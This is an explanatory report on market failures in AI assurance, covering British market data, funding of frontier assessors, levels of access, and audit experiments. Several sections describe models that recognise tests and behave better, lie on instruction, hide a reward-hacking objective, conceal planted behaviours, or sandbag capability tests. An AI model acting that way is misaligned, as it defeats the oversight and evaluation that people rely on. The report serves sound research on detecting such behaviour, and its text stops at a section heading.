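# Market failures in AI assurance: why outside assessors lack information and why new tests are underfunded

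## What AI assurance is, who sells it and who pays

AI assurance means measuring and evaluating whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, deserves trust, and communicating the result to people who have a decision to make. The company that builds a system, an organisation that uses it or an outside firm can do this work. In Britain, assurance is already a billion-pound business whose customers include banks and drug companies. Perhaps a few hundred people do this work for the world's most capable AI models. Economists and officials who have studied the trade think it supplies too little checking, of uncertain quality, and they put much of the blame on how the market works.

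### One system, three assessors

In live facial recognition, for example, a camera films a crowd and software compares each face with a police watchlist. The developer, the company that wrote the software, knows which photographs it used for training and can measure how often the program confuses two people, but it also wants to sell the product. The deployer, the police force, may know little about the training data, but it knows the lighting in the railway station, the length of the watchlist and what its officers do after an alert. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) describes how British police gave independent testing of accuracy and bias to the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, which subcontracted a private company.

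The developer, the police and the laboratory are all doing assurance, but they may be doing quite different things. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by a large group of researchers at assessment bodies, universities and think tanks, defines the terms most carefully. It defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation running it, such as finding the rate of false matches for women and for men. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, such as an error rate in the vendor's brochure. "Assessment" covers both. An audit is a more demanding kind of assessment, in which a qualified party works systematically through an organisation's records, technology and claims, compares them with stated criteria and reaches a conclusion. The laboratory has evaluated the software if it only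 publishes error rates, and has done at least part of an audit if it also reports whether those rates meet a limit fixed beforehand.

Certification attests that a product, process or person meets a standard. Accreditation means that the laboratory or certifier doing the checking has itself been found competent, impartial and consistent, in Britain by the national accreditation service, UKAS. Little of this exists yet for AI. In November 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) found no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance in the UK (*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, 2024). Ten months later, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), UKAS was piloting accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Because that certificate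 covers management, it does not establish that any particular product, such as a face-matching system, is accurate.

People in the trade use all these words loosely. The DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, notes that assurance is also called auditing or assessment, and one expert Karner and colleagues interviewed said that it means "different things to different people". One firm may offer an "audit" that consists of reading the customer's policies, while another may offer one that involves months of testing the model.

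### Four terms from economics

A market failure occurs when buyers and sellers, each acting sensibly in their own interest, fail to do something that would bring a net benefit to society, or do too much of something harmful. Information asymmetry means that one side of a transaction knows something relevant that the other side cannot observe. For example, the face-recognition vendor knows how its software performed in unpublished trials, but the police force does not.

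An externality is a cost or benefit to people outside a transaction. If a police force buys face-matching software and officers stop a passer-by because of a false match, the passer-by is harmed by a purchase they took no part in. If one force pays for a strict test that exposes a fault, and the vendor repairs it, every other force using the software benefits without paying, which is a positive externality. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who haven't paid. A published method for measuring bias in face matching is close to a public good. It costs money to devise, but rival laboratories can use it for free once it is published.

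### The general market in Britain

Britain has the most detailed official count of the business. DSIT estimated in 2024 that 524 firms were supplying AI assurance goods and services in the UK and employed 12,572 people, an average of 24 per firm. They generated an estimated £1.01 billion of gross value added, which is the value of their output minus the value of the inputs they bought. DSIT sorted the suppliers into four groups.

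| Type of supplier | Firms | Share of all suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms, with assurance among other lines of business | 182 | 35% |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 | 16% |
| In-house adopters of AI | 33 | 6% |

The market is narrower than the number of firms suggests. Developers and specialised companies employ 96% of the workforce, leaving about 500 people across the other 215 firms, or two to three each. The specialised companies, mostly small, contribute £0.36 billion of the value added. An earlier government study found only 17 of them in 2023, so their number has apparently grown fast, although the two studies may have defined the category differently.

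These firms sell technical tools for testing AI systems, and advice in the form of consulting, training and procedures that help customers set up their own checks. For the specialised companies, the important customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where firms already manage risk routinely and can add AI checks to their existing controls. The company that has built a system or plans to use it usually pays for its examination.

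The largest group of suppliers consists of companies that build AI themselves, so 524 is not a count of independent assessors. The UK government acknowledges in its roadmap that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market. DSIT plausibly suggests that what developers learn from making and testing models "may help to explain" why they are the largest group, since a supplier needs to know how a model came about and what risks it carries to build a good assurance tool.

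The roadmap's ministerial foreword repeats the figure of 524 companies, but its introduction gives an estimate of 161 "UK-based assurance firms" and attributes it to the same 2024 research. The government does not explain the difference, and no combination of the four groups above adds up to 161. The most likely explanation is that 524 counts all firms selling assurance in Britain, while 161 counts only those headquartered there. About half of the 161 would then be the 84 specialised companies, which DSIT also describes as UK-based. This is an inference, but it fits the wording better than the alternative explanation that the number of firms fell by two-thirds in ten months.

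### The frontier segment

A much smaller group of organisations examines frontier AI, which Brundage and colleagues define as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best. In January 2026 they estimated that only a few hundred full-time employees were dedicated to evaluating the safety of frontier AI, concentrated in a handful of nonprofits and government institutes.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Brundage and colleagues put its size at 21 to 50 people. By November 2026 its website listed 25 technical and 7 operations staff, besides its leadership and policy team, so it is still in or near that range. Apollo Research, which mainly studies whether models deceive their users and developers, had 15 to 20 people in January. The UK's AI Security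 Institute is much larger, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of DSIT, so taxpayers fund it, and no private assessor has a comparable source of money. Ahead of the October 2026 budget, the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That equals almost two years of funding at the January rate.

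METR is funded mainly by donations. Its donors include The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED, as well as charitable foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's publicly funded AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It does accept large quantities of free tokens from them, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the units in which developers measure the use of their models.

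METR's founder has acknowledged this dependence. An earlier forum post, *elizabethbarnes s quick takes*, listed free model access among the incentives that could work against METR's independence, along with its willingness at the time to take donations, within limits, from individual employees of AI laboratories. METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. The post also said that fundraising limits how many people METR can recruit, because it competes for them with AI companies, whose pay has been rising steeply.

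Brundage and colleagues say that organisations that assess AI generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from frontier developers. They do not break that mix down by organisation, so it does not show how Apollo in particular is funded. They roughly estimate that a fairly light audit lasting from several weeks to a few months might cost $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one over many months $1 million or more, and an arrangement with continuous access several million dollars a year. A leading AI developer could easily afford these sums, but a nonprofit with thirty-odd staff would find it much harder to pay for many such audits out of donations.

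### The diagnosis

DSIT commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to estimate the size of the British market and find out what was holding it back. The firm's summary of that work, *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*, names four barriers: information asymmetries, positive externalities, uncertainty in the AI market and coordination failure.

DSIT's findings point to two information gaps. Developers know things about their models that outside assessors do not, and customers have no established way of telling whether an assurance tool or service works. Assurance also has positive externalities, because the firm that pays for a check captures only part of its benefit. DSIT adds that companies assessing their own systems may tolerate more or less risk than the users do, and so spend the wrong amount on checking them.

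Much of the uncertainty is about the law. Firms did not know how British rules would apply in future or how they would fit with the EU's AI Act, and 43% of those surveyed felt they had a limited understanding of the regulatory approach in the UK and abroad. It is debatable whether this is a market failure, because a company that postpones buying an audit until it knows which one the law will require is behaving sensibly, and it is up to legislators to fix the problem. Coordination failure is closer to the textbook definition of a market failure. Everyone would gain from common terms and standards, but each firm has reason to wait for others to do the work of agreeing on them. In the survey, 31% cited the lack of internationally standard terminology as a barrier to understanding and using the language of assurance.

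In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government wrote that third-party firms often lack access to and insight into how developers build AI systems, which limits their ability to create tools for future capabilities and risks. It also judged market incentives to invest in innovation "currently weak". Its responses include an AI Assurance Innovation Fund and a consortium to work towards a future assurance profession. Karner and colleagues heard similar complaints from the defence and security sector, where suppliers often lack information about the customer's operations as well as about the model, so they cannot fit a test to the customer's intended use.

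The research behind this diagnosis is good evidence of what people in and around the market believe. DSIT drew on an online survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, interviews with 30 senior business leaders in three sectors, focus groups with 35 members of the public, and the economic analysis. The roadmap also drew on roundtables with industry, regulators and assurance providers, and on some commissioned research. Karner and colleagues reviewed published material and held 15 interviews. Because assessors in different settings keep reporting that they cannot get the information they need, the complaint is probably true, though assessors would also benefit if others believed it.

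There is much less evidence on how large each failure is. Frontier Economics derived its four barriers from economic theory and the characteristics of the market, and relied on interviews for its view that supply and demand both fall short of their potential. Nobody measured how much more testing would take place if, for example, access were free. DSIT estimates unmet demand at between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion, a range too wide to be of much use. One of the few firmer findings is about quality. DSIT cites a review by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, which found that 38% of the AI governance tools it examined mentioned, recommended or incorporated measures that could themselves lead to harm.

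Forecasts of market size are not evidence of market failure, although the same documents present them alongside the barriers. DSIT projected that the British market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at the pace of the previous five years, or 18–19% a year. That projection assumes that many of the barriers remain, so a market can grow fast and still be failing. The roadmap's later figure of £18.8 billion depends on removing barriers to AI adoption in general, which is different from fixing the market for AI assurance. A market can also be small because few people need the product, or large because many people buy uninformative certificates. Showing a failure requires finding checks that would be worth more than they cost but that nobody buys, or buyers who cannot tell good checks from bad.

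### From access to decision

An outside assessment has four steps. First, the assessor gets access, which for frontier models usually means sending questions to the model and reading the answers on terms the developer sets. Second, the assessor tests the model. Brundage and colleagues found that the time allowed for this rarely exceeds a few weeks and is often only days. Third, the assessor writes a report, which in their scheme should give its scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning behind them and any recommendations. In current practice, the developer can substantially influence both the scope of the work and what the assessor may publish. Finally, somebody reads the report or a summary of it and decides whether to buy, deploy, insure or permit the system.

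A test can find only what the assessor's access allows, and a report can include only what the test found and the contract permits. Readers of the report can't easily tell what is missing. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups wanted more information about assurance where the stakes were high, but not always an in-depth understanding of it. To judge whether a technology deserved trust, they looked for a familiar brand, a recommendation or a quality mark. Professional buyers can struggle too. Karner and colleagues found that government organisations had difficulty judging which assurance firms were good, and often relied on in-house checks instead.

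## How much an outside assessor can find at each level of access

Most outside assessors can only send a frontier model questions and read its answers, and some faults are nearly impossible to find that way.

### What the developer knows

If a published exam was in a model's training data, the model may do well on it from memory. The developer can check by searching that data. An assessor without access to the data will take the score as a measure of ability.

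Access to a model's internal calculations also helps assessors, because capable models can sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that a clean result from such a model is no longer strong evidence of safety. The paper proposes training a small classifier on the model's internal signals to see whether it can tell test conversations from real ones. If the classifier can, the model has the information it would need to behave differently in tests, even if nobody has caught it doing so.

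Developers also hold the results of their own earlier tests. Without those results, an outside assessor can't distinguish a company that ran a safety test twice from one that ran it ten times and published the best two runs. Safeguards also hide what a model can do. A chatbot may refuse to help with a cyberattack because the model lacks the skill, or because a separate filter blocks a request the model could fulfil. The refusal looks the same in both cases, but in the second, anyone who gets past the filter can use the model for the attack. Brundage and colleagues therefore want assessors to test versions of a system without its safeguards.

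The remaining gaps are the company's other systems and later changes to the tested one. A frontier developer runs many systems, including research models, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An assessor can correctly find that the flagship chatbot is well controlled but miss a riskier system at the same company, a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". They call changes around an unchanged model "configuration drift". The developer may loosen a filter, connect a new tool or send some users' requests to a different model, and earlier test results then no longer describe the system in use.

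### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

A neural network turns an input into an output in stages called layers. Each layer calculates a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. The activations of the hidden layers are the lists between the input and the output. The weights are the fixed numbers, set during training, that determine each layer's calculation.

With black-box access, an assessor chooses an input and sees only the final output, such as "match" or "no match" from face-matching software or the text of a chatbot's reply. Assessors do not always get even this much access. When METR investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents in 2026, it could not query the main model involved.

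Grey-box access adds some of the numbers the system calculates just before its output. The face matcher calculates a similarity score and compares it with a threshold, so a pair of photographs that barely passes and a pair that passes easily both come back as "match". An assessor who sees the score can tell them apart. For a language model, the equivalent is the probability it gave to each word.

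White-box access gives an assessor the model's activations and weights. The assessor can trace how the model reached an answer, and can also change the model, for example by training it a little further to see what it is capable of. White-box access typically also covers the training procedure and source code, but not the training data (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*).

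In the 2024 debate over how much access assessors need, Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the best-known case for more in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They argued that white-box access lets assessors search for failures more efficiently, diagnose them with tools that interpret the activations, and use further training to bring out knowledge the model does not normally show. They also asked for "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, data and other information about how the company built and uses the system. They wanted assessors to disclose what access they had, since otherwise nobody can interpret the result.

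Cathy O'Neil, whose company does black-box audits, disagreed in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), describing the paper as what happens when academics write about work done mostly outside academia. Cen and Alur treated black-box access as the minimum rather than the ideal. They valued it mainly because the outputs are evidence about the actual system and because an assessor can put the same question to a computer as often as they like, which they can't do with a human decision-maker.

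### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested the argument experimentally in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They replaced the human assessor with a probe, a small neural network that takes in whatever the assessor is allowed to see and returns a verdict. They varied the level of access, the amount of data (the number of queries and responses) and the computing power (the size of the probe), and ran every combination 64 times. If a probe with little access and many queries does as well as one with a lot of access and few queries, access and queries can substitute for each other.

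They began with fairness. The probe had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = | average of f(x) over group 1 − average of f(x) over group 0 |

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for person x. If a lender's model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, rewarding a wide gap in some and penalising it in others. The probe then estimated the gap in previously unseen classifiers, using between 4 and 100 queries.

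Among the larger probes, sending more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Using a bigger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Extra access to the model's hidden layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This small benefit is expected, because the gap in approval rates is a property of the model's outputs and the main difficulty is collecting enough of them. If an assessor skips the probe, queries the model about 50 people from each group and compares the approval rates, the standard error of the estimated gap can be as large as 0.10. Reducing it to 0.01 takes a hundred times as many queries.

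The second task was to catch a developer that cheats by answering a query with the model's genuine response to a different one. To make the switch hard to spot, the researchers used the response to a nearby example on which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

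With access only to the model's yes-or-no answer, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average. Adding the last hidden layer raised the average by another 0.06, the middle layer then added almost nothing, and the first hidden layer, nearest the input, added another 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and bigger probes rarely helped. In this case, more data and computing did not make up for missing access. The average with full access was still only around 0.69, though that includes probes trained on a single query per model.

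An assessor needs more access to catch a more careful cheat. When the researchers dropped the requirement of equal confidence, the raw score alone allowed near-perfect detection, because the substitutes then had scores close to zero. The developer in the experiment always handed over real activations, but for the wrong query. A more determined developer might be harder to catch. Goyal and colleagues think that faking many layers consistently would be hard, but they did not test this.

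Both of these results come from toy models. Each classifier takes five numbers as input and has hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units, for a total of 865 parameters, while a large language model has tens of billions. A hundred queries can cover a five-number input reasonably well, but they would cover very little of the range of photographs a face matcher might receive. The researchers also trained their probes on about a thousand similar models for which they knew the right answer, and no working assessor has such a set. The fairness result will probably hold for larger systems, since it follows from the definition of a fairness gap, although it could take far more queries. There is much less reason to expect the first hidden layer to be informative and the middle one useless in a network a hundred million times the size.

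### Detecting lies in language models

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four real language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked each model whether a simple statement was true, and the model had hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions. The table gives the largest probe's average AUROC across the four models.

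| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Access to the first hidden layer accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less on average. More data can partly substitute for access. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts helped most when the probe had no access to hidden layers, but a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers still did slightly worse than one with 100 transcripts and a single hidden layer. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

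The scores behind these averages varied considerably by model. A smaller probe that read only the text scored 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma, and full access raised those scores by 0.21 and 0.08. Mistral was also the only model for which extra data could make up for missing hidden layers. An access rule based on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little access for another.

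The table probably understates by a wide margin what an assessor can find with black-box access. The probe used only the word counts of each reply, ignored word order, and had no general knowledge. Yet the lies were wrong answers to easy factual questions, such as whether Bishkek is the name of a city. An assessor with an encyclopaedia could catch almost all of them from the text. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are a lower bound on what each level of access allows, because a better method could get more out of the same information.

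The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they were not trained on. The researchers tested three, including one in which the model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question and one in which it deliberately picks the wrong option. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the wrong-option lies, probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts made probes with access to hidden layers slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar kinds of lie, and more access also made detection of the wrong-option lies slightly worse. The probes may have learned to detect an instruction to lie rather than lying itself. An assessor rarely knows beforehand what sort of deception to look for, so 0.67 is a better guide than 0.99 to how well this method would work in practice.

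### Searching for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that was closer to a real investigation. The researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then gave the model to four teams who did not know what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study the weights and the training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

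The result rests on the failure of a single black-box team, which may have been unlucky or less skilled. The teams also differed in their access to both the weights and the training data, so the game does not show how much each contributed to the advantage.

Games like this are hard to repeat, because people who know the answer cannot play again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Llama, using four training recipes for each of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of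 each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools (58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%) were all black-box. In each, a second AI model wrote a large and varied batch of prompts, and the investigator read the answers. White-box tools did worse. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three or four points. A tool that adjusted the activations to make a model more honest cut overall success to 22.3%, because the adjusted models often admitted to faults they did not have and the investigator wasted effort pursuing them.

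An assessor can have the right information and still miss the fault. For one model that cheated on programming problems, an interpretability tool picked out internal features related to the format of programming contests. This was a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

This is the best evidence so far against the idea that white-box access automatically improves an assessment, but it has limits. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is well behind today's best models, and a more capable one might make better use of the internals. The most successful black-box tools also need more access than a customer's chat window gives. One, for example, makes the model write the user's side of the conversation, and another has it continue raw text with no conversation, so a developer would have to allow this. Neither kind of access helped much with the best-hidden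 behaviours. On the hardest group of models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 points.

Sheshadri and colleagues also mention an experiment that suggests the opposite. In 2025, Taylor and colleagues ran a game in which some models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on capability tests. Black-box access was not enough to identify them. An assessor who can only ask a model questions has trouble proving that it could have given a better answer.

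### What computing power can buy

An AI assessor that can only query a model can already find many flaws in simpler models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict how patients would fare after a stroke, then made 24 flawed copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed a known risk factor so that it appeared protective, and some contained a sudden jump in risk with no medical basis. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examined each copy three times, seeing only its predictions, and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A typical run took 16 minutes. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed risk factors.

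Access to the weights made little difference in a test by Liu and Yang. They gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two neural networks and asked it to write a formula that reproduced the networks' predictions. The formula explained 95.1% of the variation, compared with 94.7% when GPT-6 Astra could only query the networks.

Its reports were much less reliable than its detection rate suggests. In 21 of 24 runs on the eight clean models, it listed at least one problem. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check, 60% failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Most of those described something real but too small to pass, and a developer would still have had to sort through them. The instructions also named the three types of problem to look for, so it was not searching for unknown types. A short program written for the same purpose found all 24 flaws. These models take only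 25 inputs, so a machine can explore them fairly thoroughly, which nobody can do with every possible conversation.

An assessor can use more queries and computing to make up for limited access only if it has them. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), the evaluation standard AEF-1 requires at minimum that an independent assessor can query the model freely, has enough computing and time, and controls the method. Many evaluators do not meet this minimum. When Kenya's AI Safety Institute took part in an international test of AI agents in 2025, its researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues found no record that the institute ran any of the models itself.

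### Four levels of assurance

All these experiments concern access to a model. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that also covers the company behind the model. At higher levels, the assessor has checked more for itself and takes less on the company's word.

| Level | Main access | What the assessor takes on trust | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
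| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of the system, word probabilities, some internal documents | Most of what the company states | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, records of decisions and past incidents, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the assessor | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring, power to examine any process | The monitoring works, and at least one assessor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
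| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | No evasion method exists that the designers have never thought of | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, an assessor can find dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but not a system the company doesn't mention. At AAL-2, the assessor reruns some of the company's own tests, which would expose a developer that had published only its best results. The assessor also checks that customers are using the model it examined, though a company determined to hide a training run could still do so.

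At AAL-3, assessors would track the company's use of computing power over several years, so that a large undisclosed training run would show up as missing capacity. AAL-4 assumes a well-resourced opponent that takes every chance to cheat. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, and they compare the confidence required to that needed for arms control. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Their dates for both assume significant investment would begin soon.

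The scale is a proposal based on expert judgement and on practice in other industries. Nobody has tested it by having assessors with different levels of access examine the same company and counting the faults each one finds. But it covers faults that the experiments leave out, such as a forgotten internal tool or a recently loosened filter. Neither changes the weights of the model under test, so an assessor could read every activation and still miss them. Staff interviews, logs and records of computing use are more promising places to look.

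### Diminishing returns

Within a single model, the value of extra access often falls quickly. For lie detection, access to one hidden layer was nearly as useful as access to six, and for fairness, the outputs alone were almost enough. That should make a compromise easier, since a developer could share a narrow set of internal signals and keep the weights private. Goyal and colleagues therefore suggest that rules specify access, data and computing together for each type of audit, instead of setting a level of access alone.

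The gains from deeper access don't shrink reliably enough to justify always stopping at the first layer. In the cheating-developer task, an assessor who stopped when the middle layer added nothing would have missed the gain from the next one. Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator got little from white-box access partly because it used the tools badly, and better tools or investigators could change that within a year. The results so far suggest that the first step beyond the bare output can help a great deal when the fault involves deception, but very little when the fault is plain in the outputs and the assessor can send enough queries to find it.

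## Why developers withhold information and how it could be shared safely

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why a firm might reveal what it knows about its product even if no law requires it to. Firms with good products gain by proving it, so buyers suspect the worst of any firm that stays silent.

### When silence gives a firm away

Suppose that firms are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 100, that each knows its own quality, and that buyers pay whatever they expect a product's quality to be. If no firm discloses its quality, buyers pay 50 for every product. A firm of quality 90 can earn 40 more by proving its quality, and every other firm above 50 also gains by disclosing. Once all of those firms have disclosed, the silent firms average only 25. Now every silent firm above 25 gains by disclosing, the average of the rest falls again, and this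 continues until only the worst firm has no reason to disclose.

Grossman and Milgrom assumed that disclosure was free. If it costs c, in the same units as quality, the process stops early. Let t be the quality at which a firm is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. The silent firms then range from 0 to t, and buyers pay t/2 for their products, so

t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

If c is 20, the bottom 40% of firms stay silent. A firm of quality 35 is worth more than the 20 that buyers pay when a firm stays silent, but proving its quality would leave it with only 15. If c is 50, nobody gains by disclosing. Even a perfect firm would keep only 50 after paying the cost, and buyers already pay 50 when every firm is silent.

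Withholding information harms society when someone would have acted on it, for instance by not connecting a faulty model to a hospital's records. If the information would only change who gets paid, withholding it causes no overall loss and saves the firm the cost of disclosure.

### Where the argument breaks down for AI

For an AI developer, c can be large because the evidence that a model is safe may also reveal how the company built it. Its size depends heavily on the audience, since publishing a training method reveals it to every rival, while showing it to one assessor under contract does not. In the example, cutting c from 50 to 10 would shrink the silent group from all firms to the bottom fifth, which is the economic case for safer ways to share information.

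Grossman and Milgrom also assumed that a firm can withhold the truth but cannot lie. If firms could claim a quality of 100 without anyone checking, they all would, and the claim would be uninformative. When a developer reports a low rate of dangerous answers, readers have to trust its choice of questions, its scoring and its selection of runs. An outside assessor could check these, but only with access that the developer can refuse.

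Buyers must also notice when a firm discloses nothing. Suppose disclosure is free, but half the buyers assume that a product without disclosure is average, while the other half reason as Grossman and Milgrom expected. If the price is the mean of what the two halves would pay, the bottom third of firms will disclose nothing. Few readers of an AI safety report know which tests the developer could have run, so the share who miss an omission may be well over half.

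Firms can also share little with assessors because they don't know their system's risks, which is one of the reasons the UK government lists in its roadmap. A company that has never looked for a fault has nothing to disclose, and buyers who can't tell whether a firm is unaware of a fault or hiding it have less reason to punish the firm in either case.

### Testing the developers' reasons

Goyal and colleagues say companies are reluctant to share information because of trade secrets and privacy. By using a model, outsiders can work out some of its characteristics, recover pieces of its training data, or "distil" it by training another model on its answers. But a developer that sells access to the public already runs this risk with every customer, and an assessor adds little to it. The objection is stronger for training methods and unreleased models, which rivals cannot otherwise see. Even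 so, Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential acquirers and the security testers they hire to attack their systems. They also propose cooling-off periods for moves between auditing and industry, mainly to protect assessors' independence. These would also reduce the risk from assessors later taking jobs with competitors.

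The security objection is harder to dismiss. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts the dangers of outside access into seven categories. A dishonest assessor, or a spy using one, could steal the model, reconstruct its capabilities, tamper with it or learn to bypass its safeguards. A careless assessor could expose material by accident, have a password stolen, or keep a working login after the project ends. The framework rates the severity of each danger for six types of access, from simple queries to use of the computing infrastructure. The ratings came from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers, and Google supported the project. They are informed judgements about what could go wrong and don't measure how often assessors have leaked anything.

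Customers' conversations can contain medical details or company secrets, so developers have good reason to be careful with them. But privacy is a weak reason to withhold test results, because the assessor usually writes the test questions, and they contain no customer information.

Outside checks also take up staff time, often at the worst moment. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes the weeks before a launch as intense and sometimes chaotic, and gives a hypothetical example of a test meant to run ten times. Technical problems spoil three runs, and because everyone else is ready to launch, the team reports five runs instead of repeating the test. The demand on staff is real, but the company chooses its own launch date. Vague requests make the problem worse. According to the UK government, firms that do not know what an assessor needs may fear sharing too much and putting their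 systems at risk. The government has tasked its planned consortium with mapping the information that each type of assurance service requires.

Companies also withhold information because they fear lawsuits, though they have less reason to publicize this motive. If an assessor records a fault, a claimant or regulator may later use the record to show that the company knew about it, whereas a company that never commissioned the test has no such record. Withholding information for this reason protects only the firm, and the motive is strongest for the faults that the public would most want to hear about. Even so, punishing companies only for faults they had recorded would discourage them from looking for faults.

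### Whom the secrecy protects

Withholding some kinds of information also protects people outside the company. A thief who obtained a model's weights could train its safeguards away, and detailed instructions for making a pathogen are dangerous no matter who publishes them. Secrecy about training methods mainly protects the developer's lead over its rivals, though society has some interest in rewarding companies that invent new methods. Withholding information to hide a bad result, avoid a lawsuit or keep to a launch date benefits only the developer.

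SecureBio tests whether AI models could help people misuse biology. Under its published rules, it withholds hazardous material and protected intellectual property, but does not let a developer redact results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. If it redacts something, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

A useful report can reveal a good deal without disclosing either kind of secret. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government's innovation department (ISED), recommends explaining why an evaluation exists, which risks or opportunities it tests for, and the contexts to which its results apply. This information would be of little help to a thief or a rival. But the developer usually decides what counts as a legitimate secret, and it can label an embarrassing fact as intellectual property.

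### How developers set the terms

Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant access to non-public information through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a short report reflects a system with few problems or a restrictive contract.

Developers also decide whether an assessment happens at all. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading developers' industry body, describes its members' practices for using outside assessments "where appropriate". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' written safety commitments. One developer scored 25% for outside replication of its tests because it had promised to involve outsiders in testing its safeguards only if it judged that a deployment warranted it, and had not explicitly committed to having any tests repeated.

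An assessor who accepts such terms also has to consider whether the developer will hire them again. Adan and colleagues classify free computing credits from a developer as only partly under the assessor's control, because the developer can withdraw them. They cite earlier research on how this kind of dependence can discourage researchers from publishing unwelcome findings, even without censorship. Direct payment from the developer creates a similar bias.

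### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach

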